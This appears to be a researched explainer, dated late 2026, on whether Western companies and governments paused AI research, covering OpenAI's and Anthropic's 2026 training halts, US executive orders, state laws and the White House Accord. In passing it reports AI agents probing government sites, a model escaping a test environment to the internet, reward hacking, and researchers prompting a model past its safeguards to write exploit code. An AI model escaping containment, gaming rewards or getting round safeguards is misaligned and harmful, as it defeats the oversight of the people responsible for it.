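# Has the West paused or slowed AI research out of fear, and does competition with China and India make slowing impossible?

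## What would count as pausing or slowing AI research?

Western countries have not stopped AI research. As of early December 2026, no Western government had ordered a general halt. President Donald Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed parts of their training in 2026, for days or weeks at a time. Because of competition with China, a company or country has more to lose by slowing down alone, but that competition did not prevent those pauses. India does not yet build models that could put it in the lead.

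The argument is mostly about frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Few organisations can afford to make one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Europe's leading developer is Mistral, in Paris. In China, the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance compete with younger firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. India's developers include Sarvam AI, which concentrates on Indian languages, but the report's table of example systems contains no Indian one.

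### How developers make a frontier model

The work starts with research, in which staff at a lab (a company or institute that builds such models) try new methods on small models, choose and clean the data, and estimate the results of a larger training run.

The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. A language model receives a piece of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. This process repeats on thousands of specialised chips until the model predicts well. The processing power it takes is called compute.

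Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the results, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. A known weakness is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its makers wanted. Reinforcement learning has also become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, while gains since January 2025 have increasingly come from later training and from giving models more compute when they answer. A lab that halts reinforcement learning now therefore gives up more than it would have in 2023.

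Testers then check what the model can do, such as whether it can break into computer systems, and how it behaves. The lab's own staff use it, which specialists call internal deployment. Finally, the lab releases it, sometimes to selected partners before the public.

In practice, these stages overlap. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that Anthropic's staff were using snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late part of its training. The development of one model also runs into that of the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude" (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). If models came to do this work largely by themselves, and each generation did it better than the last, the process would be recursive self-improvement.

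### What a pause can stop

A pause is a temporary stop to a specific activity. It matters which activity stops, because a lab can stop one stage of its work and continue most of the others.

| What the lab stops | What can go on meanwhile |
|---|---|
| Research on new methods | Training runs that have already begun; sale of existing models |
| Pretraining of a new model | Reinforcement learning on older models; research; releases |
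| Reinforcement learning | Pretraining; small experiments; testing |
| Some kinds of testing | Training and internal use, with less knowledge of the model's dangers |
| Internal use of the newest model | Work by human researchers, with help from older models |
| Release | Everything above |

One announcement can cover several rows. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products also continued.

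The last row causes the most confusion, since release is the only stage that the public sees. For example, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites this as a case of a company keeping its progress to itself. Pistillo cites the same six months as a case of internal deployment, because OpenAI had the model available in-house throughout. Both descriptions are right, since customers waited half a year while OpenAI's researchers had a better tool than anybody outside the company.

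That gap may widen. Of the 20 participants in *AI Researchers' Views* who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected labs to release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, likewise predicts that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, and that competition may lead them to release less. In September 2026, Elon Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

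However, a lab does not necessarily use a model it has not released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, writing training code or maintaining core systems, and treats models that are merely unreleased separately. An unreleased model speeds up the development of its successor if it writes the successor's training code, but not if it sits unused during a legal review.

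People who want a real stop to capability gains have had to write their proposals accordingly. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, contains several. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, expressly including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. A milder version would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that the company must publish, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. The forecasters assume that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by about as much as another 5% of compute would. A third proposal would not restrict training, but would allow labs to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would slow a company down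 without requiring it to pause anything.

### Slower than what?

It is fairly easy to tell whether a training run has stopped, at least for people inside the company. A slowdown in AI research is harder to establish because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

Suppose that a lab's best model improves by 10 points in one year on some scale of ability. The next year, AI assistants would have raised the gain to 20 points, but new safety procedures hold it to 15. Progress is then 50% faster than the year before, but 25% slower than it would have been without the procedures. Two people who agree on these figures can still disagree about whether the lab has slowed down if they compare its progress with different baselines.

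Since the summer of 2026, many advocates of a slowdown have preferred the word "pacing", meaning slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described it as the more anodyne term. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, but still argued for slowing down. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, objected to thinking of pacing as a fixed delay. Axios reported that she took it to mean that labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable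 safety standards.

"Enough time" does not specify a duration, and the vagueness has drawn criticism. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, judged that "pacing" could cover many different policies and proposed a conditional version. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Companies would have incentives to move staff and compute from that work into safety or wider use of existing models only after they crossed such a threshold. Under this version, paced development might still be much faster than development in 2026. In "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that made the word popular, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development in case that became necessary, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than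 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

We can't observe how fast research would have gone without a slowdown, and using the earlier trend as a substitute can mislead. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models had begun to help build their successors. If so, a lab could lose a good deal of progress to safety work and still beat the previous year's pace. The length of a pause can also mislead. Two weeks without reinforcement learning can delay progress by less than two weeks if staff use the time for other work, or by more if later runs depended on the missing one. After OpenAI's August announcement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. Liu (2026) reported his comments in *OpenAI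 puts frontier model training on hold for two weeks*, a Chinese-language article for the business outlet Yicai.

### Three tests

Who stops the activity, and for how long, also matters. A company can pause only its own work and can resume at any time, while a government can bind every company in its territory. A group of states could bind most frontier developers if each had some way to verify that the others were complying. OpenAI's second halt of 2026 lasted from late September to 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a much larger pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key actor, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs would not act. The letter,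 too, stated that this was not a pause on AI development in general.

The reason for a pause also matters. Besides fear, labs stop training runs because of disappointing results, chip shortages, or a law or court order, and outsiders can seldom tell which reason applies. Liu quotes online commenters who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become the industry's standard excuse for a run that had gone badly, and no one outside the company could refute them. A company's own explanation is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger when the stop follows a known incident, when the company loses something by stopping, and when it names conditions for restarting that outsiders can check. When a law forces the stop, the motives that matter are those of the lawmakers, who may have been worried about AI getting out of control or about something else, such as copyright.

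The claim that the West halted AI research out of fear thus contains three claims, and each needs its own test:

1. What stopped? It may have been research as a whole, one kind of training, one run, or only a release.
2. Who stopped it? A company's decision is not a country's, and one country's decision is not the West's.
3. Was fear of the consequences the reason? Worry about harm that the model might do counts here. Poor results, missing chips and unrelated legal trouble do not.

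A hypothetical lab finishes a model in March and plans to release it on 1 April. Its testers find it is good at breaking into computer networks. The lab announces a delay until 1 May to build safeguards, and newspapers report that it is slowing down. During April, its engineers use the finished model to write code for the next one, which is already in pretraining.

On the first test, only a release stopped. On the second, one company stopped it, with no government involved. On the third, the reason was fear, at least according to the lab, though this would be less clear if the lab had also lacked the chips to serve new customers in April. The case therefore gives some support to the claim that a Western company delayed a product out of fear of what it could do, but none to the claim that AI research stopped. Research may not even have slowed, because the delay freed chips that would have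 served customers in April, and if the lab used them for the successor, the delay sped up work on the next model.

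## Where does the belief that the West stopped AI research come from?

Several widely reported episodes between 2017 and 2026 could have given people the impression that the West had stopped AI research out of fear, though nobody can trace the belief to one source with certainty. In some episodes a company or regulator did stop something, while in others people called for a stop that didn't happen.

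### Facebook's chatbots, 2017

At the end of July 2017, news outlets in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down an AI system because its chatbots had invented their own language. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language" (Kahn, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, 2026). The Sun asked whether machines were taking over (The Register, *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots*, 2017). In India, Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* said this was because "things got out of hand".

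Lewis, Yarats and colleagues ran the experiment for *Deal or No Deal* (2017), a paper on building chatbots that could negotiate with people in English. Two negotiators had to agree on how to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each knew only what the items were worth to itself. If they failed to agree, both scored zero. The researchers first trained a model to imitate people, using 5,808 human negotiations. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which it bargained with another chatbot in about 4,000 simulated conversations and was scored on the value of its deals.

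The chatbots could reach a good deal without using good English, so when the researchers let both learn from their bargaining, they drifted into lines such as "i can i i everything else". Such lines may have had a meaning. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained in remarks reprinted by Snopes that a chatbot might repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. The researchers corrected the drift by letting only one chatbot learn while the other kept imitating people, and by mixing in regular training on human conversations. Facebook described both the drift and the remedy in a blog post on 14 June, six weeks before the alarm.

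Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traced how the story spread. On 14 July the design website Co.Design printed a sample of the odd dialogue and correctly reported that Facebook had chosen to make the chatbots use plain English. On 29 July the website Inquisitr used the same sample in a story about the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. Tech Times followed Inquisitr, and the Indian news agency IANS followed Tech Times. Most of the Indian outlets that carried the story took it from IANS, and by then the change to the experiment was being reported as an emergency shutdown.

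Mike Lewis, the paper's lead author, told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." His team had ended some experiments because the chatbots weren't using English words as people do. He added that, by the newspapers' standard, every AI researcher shuts down AI whenever they stop a job on a machine. The research continued, and in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, published that December, Yarats and Lewis (2017) again had chatbots learn by bargaining with each other, this time with a method that kept their language human.

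The story is therefore wrong about what was stopped, who stopped it, and why. One research team stopped a few experimental runs because a private language is useless in a chatbot meant to talk to people, and the idea that they acted out of fear came from the news coverage.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI did hold back its language model GPT-2 out of fear. The model, announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could continue almost any opening with a page of plausible prose. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed ways in which people might misuse it, such as fake news articles, online impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a technical paper and a much smaller version instead. The Independent reported the news under the headline *AI text generator too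 dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). OpenAI was more tentative in its announcement, where it called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

The delay lasted nine months. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that OpenAI released the model in four sizes, from smallest to largest, while it continued research internally and with outside partners. The full version came out on 5 November 2019, as Synced (2019) reported. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it conceded that it could not know of every threat. A survey by its partners at Cornell University also suggested that releasing the full version would add little danger. People gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. Other developers had meanwhile released larger language models.

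OpenAI delayed one release out of concern about what the model could do. Outside researchers may have lost some time, since they had to do without the full model or build something similar themselves. OpenAI's own research did not stop. In its announcement, the company argued that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI progress as a whole. Its next model, GPT-3, followed in 2020 with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

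A reader who saw only the phrase "too dangerous to release" could easily mistake the withheld release for the end of OpenAI's research on the technology.

### The open letter of March 2023

The word "pause" entered the public debate on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. The letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months, but only in "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", the best model then on the market. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to check. The letter's web page shows 31,810 signatures.

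Within days, the Future of Life Institute was correcting misreadings in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It explained that the request applied to a very small number of developers and did not imply a ban on AI research or on products already in use. The institute suggested a limit on training compute to make "more powerful than GPT-4" measurable, and said six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Some early signatures were fake because the letter leaked before its planned publication and pranksters added other people's names.

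No lab announced that it would comply. The nearest thing to a pause was a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April. An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and Altman replied, "We are not and won't for some time," as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He was correcting the claim, not agreeing to a pause, and by his account OpenAI had no GPT-5 training run to stop. According to Business Insider, he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust but complained that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

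Other developers were building AI systems. Google DeepMind was developing its Gemini model by June, as The Decoder (2023) noted. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had founded X.AI on 9 March, weeks before signing, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. He had also reportedly bought thousands of Nvidia processors for it, and by July the company had a public website and a named safety adviser, Fortune (2023) reported.

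When the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute wrote that "a pause never materialized" and that competition between the companies had, if anything, intensified. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that the companies were locked in a "race to the bottom". He had not expected the letter to stop them. In *The Pause Letter*, the institute's review a year after publication, Aguirre (2024) found that the companies had probably sped up. This is strong evidence that the letter did not bring about a pause, because the institute had a strong reason to claim success.

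The letter passes only the third test. Its signatories feared the consequences, but no research stopped and nobody decided to stop any. Counting the letter as a pause confuses a call for a pause with a decision to pause. Readers of news reports can easily make this mistake if they remember "experts call for a halt to AI training" as "a halt to AI training".

### Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023

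Nine days after the letter appeared, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order that OpenAI stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The timing made the letter and the order easy to confuse. The regulator objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and told people too little about it, that a recent fault had exposed some users' data, and that nothing kept children away from unsuitable answers. OpenAI added privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and an age check. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks.

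Of the episodes before 2026, this is the only one in which a state forced a developer to stop anything. The order stopped the use of one product in one country, mainly on privacy grounds, and did not forbid OpenAI to develop new models. The concern about children comes closest to a fear of what the model might do, but it has little to do with AI escaping human control.

Still, the Italian order was soon being discussed alongside Altman's remark about GPT-5, as in *GPT-5 not in training yet*, a student essay on the Finnish website Proakatemia. The essay's full title includes the question of whether somebody is "scared of something", but its text suggests that fear of stronger models may not have been Altman's reason. A reader who remembers only the title and the ban is left with the impression that a Western country banned AI and a Western company stopped making it, which is most of the belief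 that the West stopped AI research.

### The superintelligence statement, 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute presented the Statement on Superintelligence, which was shorter and more sweeping than the 2023 letter. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at practically every mental task, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute lists 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as for the 2023 letter.

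The 2023 letter called for a temporary pause, while the statement called for a ban with no time limit on superintelligence, which did not yet exist, and set no technical threshold at which the ban would begin. A government could have adopted the ban without stopping most AI research. No Western government did, and in August 2026 OpenAI was reporting rapid progress in its internal research. The statement is easier to misread now than when it appeared. Since 29 September 2026, "super intelligence" has been the US government's official name for AI of any kind, so a call to prohibit superintelligence can look like a call to prohibit AI.

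### The headlines of 2026

From August 2026 the reports had more basis, because companies did interrupt parts of their training, but headlines still varied widely in how much they claimed. On 18 August, OpenAI said its partial stop to training had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Many other jobs involving its new model, Astra, were also on hold until they met stricter security rules.

Two days later, Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, described an "indefinite training halt". The phrase fits the company's largest planned run, which had no restart date, but not the two-week reinforcement learning pause or the smaller-scale training that was still going on. The headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) is also broad, though the article's first sentence narrows it to "some of its most advanced models". Help Net Security's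 headline, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, accurately identifies what stopped and is one word shorter than Dupré's full headline.

The broadest claim came from Brazil in late September, after OpenAI's second halt. Superinteressante published an article headlined *OpenAI decide pausar o desenvolvimento de novas IAs* ("OpenAI decides to pause the development of new AIs"). According to the article, OpenAI was pausing all training, testing and use of its most advanced models because one of them had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internet. This halt was far larger than the one in August, so the headline is less exaggerated than it may seem. But it omits that the pause applied only to the most advanced models, and like most headlines it gives no end date. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but someone who sees the headline in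 December will still read that the company has decided to stop.

Headlines can also understate a slowdown in research. The title of Axios' 7 August article, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), mentioned only the release, but the article reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development and pause internal work that fell short of its security requirements.

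None of these reports was about the West as a whole. In mid-August, the two leading American labs publicly disagreed. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. By early September, Anthropic had interrupted only some of its own training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The two companies had acted at different times and on their own authority. Despite its broad headline, Superinteressante's article reported that the White House had been reluctant to impose rules that would slow development. The article does not support generalizing from OpenAI to the United States, let alone to the West.

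That step is easy to take because so few companies build frontier models that each can seem to stand for its country. It became easier in September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow frontier development, as Business Standard reported. Unlike most signatories of the 2023 letter, these four men lead organisations that have training runs to stop. Yet a leader's support for restraint does not reliably predict what that leader's company will do. OpenAI halted its most advanced work later that month, but after a specific security failure, and Musk signed the 2023 letter within weeks of founding a new AI company.

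## Has any Western government stopped or slowed AI research?

As of early December 2026, no Western government has forbidden a company to train a frontier model. The United States came closest in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of one model. Both steps kept finished models from the general public for two or three weeks. Most other Western rules on frontier AI require developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents. This work takes staff time, but a company can do it while training a model.

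### Federal rules up to 2025

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which set the first American rules aimed at frontier training. A company that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) had to tell the government about the run, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. The company did not need permission to start training.

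Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In July his administration published a strategy for winning what it called the AI race. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's guide to the strategy, lists faster innovation and building AI infrastructure among its main aims. Alongside the strategy, Trump signed an order to speed up permits for data centres, where companies train and run their models. Federal policy in 2025 therefore aimed to speed up AI research rather than stop it.

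### The interventions of June 2026

The administration changed course in 2026 as models became good at breaking into computer systems. Semafor described this as a shift toward "AI interventionism" by a government that had begun by removing Biden's safety reviews.

On 2 June Trump signed an order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It provides for a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to require a licence for developing or releasing models. The access period need not delay a release by its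 full length, because a company can use the time to finish its own tests.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government acted much more forcefully. The Commerce Department placed two Anthropic models under export controls, which are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. Anthropic had released both on 9 June as versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The controls required Anthropic to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut both models off for everybody. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*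 (2026), the department's action was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software weaknesses and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. It had given the same exploit task to older and smaller models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every model it tested succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if the result is right, the order withheld very little from a foreign attacker, who could have used Kimi instead.

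Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 18 days.

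This episode fits the belief in a fearful West better than any before it, because a national government acted out of worry about what people could do with a model. But the order took a finished product off the market, and Anthropic could go on training the next one. The order may have affected research because it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who could have lost the use of the company's best model in their own work. Anthropic mentions no interruption to training in its account of the episode.

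Anthropic warned at the time that applying the government's standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", LBC reported. That would have stopped releases rather than research, but it could have slowed research indirectly, because developers pay for training partly with revenue from customers.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that on 25 June two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science policy, asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. No American administration had previously asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that the first group had 20 partners and that Sam Altman had told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg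 and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 26 June. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had good reason to agree because the government had just forced a rival's model off the market. The difference between a request and an order was not very clear that month. The restriction lasted about two weeks and applied only to customers.

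The government then tried to make such reviews more regular, though not more public. On 4 August officials went through a draft of the voluntary review framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only participating companies would learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The secrecy also makes any slowdown hard to measure, because if a company holds a model back for three weeks at officials' request, outsiders may see only a later launch date.

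### Trump's refusal to slow down, and the White House Accord

Even so, Trump had not accepted the case for slowing development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the next day reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether he agreed. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, add that he accepted a need for some regulation without giving specifics, and that he expected winning to help with the risks. The day after that, he called the idea of a robot takeover a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

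David Sacks, who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, argued instead that companies frightened by their unreleased models could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right about the law, since no federal rule requires a company to keep training. But he did not address Amodei's main point, that one company acting alone would not be enough.

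On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that the others use. In Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the commitments appear as four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems without authorisation.
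2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company repairs what is wrong.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common government auditor nor prescribes one method of testing, so each company can choose its own examiner and may be tested differently from its rivals. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to work out shared standards. The text, as quoted by IANS, leaves open whether these steps should one day become law. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only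 "a start", while Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies had accepted responsibility.

The accord could slow a company if an auditor found a serious fault and the board insisted on repairing it before training continued. But no clause requires the company to stop training in the meantime. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, the company's second training halt was still in force. That halt went further than anything the accord requires.

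The administration has since added dates. In October Trump announced a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to coordinate the government's efforts so that America keeps its lead in the technology, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal monitoring team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists no date by which anyone must slow or stop training. Outsiders won't be able to judge whether the companies have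 kept these promises until February at the earliest.

### State laws

Because there is so little binding federal law, the states have written most of the American rules for frontier AI developers. California came closest to setting conditions on training itself. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill also forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of their use and could give the public a false sense of security.

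A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, which gives officials some information about unreleased models. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model.

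Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Once the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

A company can comply with both laws without interrupting a training run. Their main effect on speed is probably indirect. Developers must publish safety plans, and regulators, journalists and courts can use a published plan against a developer that ignores it. This gives developers a reason to wait when their plans require it.

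The technology industry and the White House have strongly resisted even these reporting laws and would prefer one light national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the dispute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That July the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, voted to seek comment on a statement that federal rules can displace state laws like Colorado's.

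None of these moves was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president cannot abolish state laws by order. Pressure has still worked in individual states. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), and Colorado replaced that law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. In Utah, a Republican legislator proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote to the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*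 (2026) recounts.

The federal government intervened in Utah to stop a state bill that would have made AI companies describe their precautions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government halted research out of fear.

### Congress and the courts

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of 2 December 2026, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. That may change because Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, although Trump can veto what they pass. Their main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have blocked new state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it so that it does not override stricter state laws. The new version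 would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trahan's Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

Those duties would still allow companies to train AI models. A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, but it remains in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

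A court could in theory act sooner. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order to halt further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit rests on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Such an order would be the first government act in this history to stop frontier training as such. The plaintiffs are private organisations, though, and their suit does not itself stop development.

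Local restrictions may be a more practical way to slow AI research. In the November elections voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company refused in one county may build in another, but enough refusals would reduce or delay the supply of compute. The motives are mixed. Superville and Tang mention farmland, water supplies and electricity bills as common complaints, which have little to do with fear of what AI might do.

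### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the most extensive AI law in the West. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the act regulates particular uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants.

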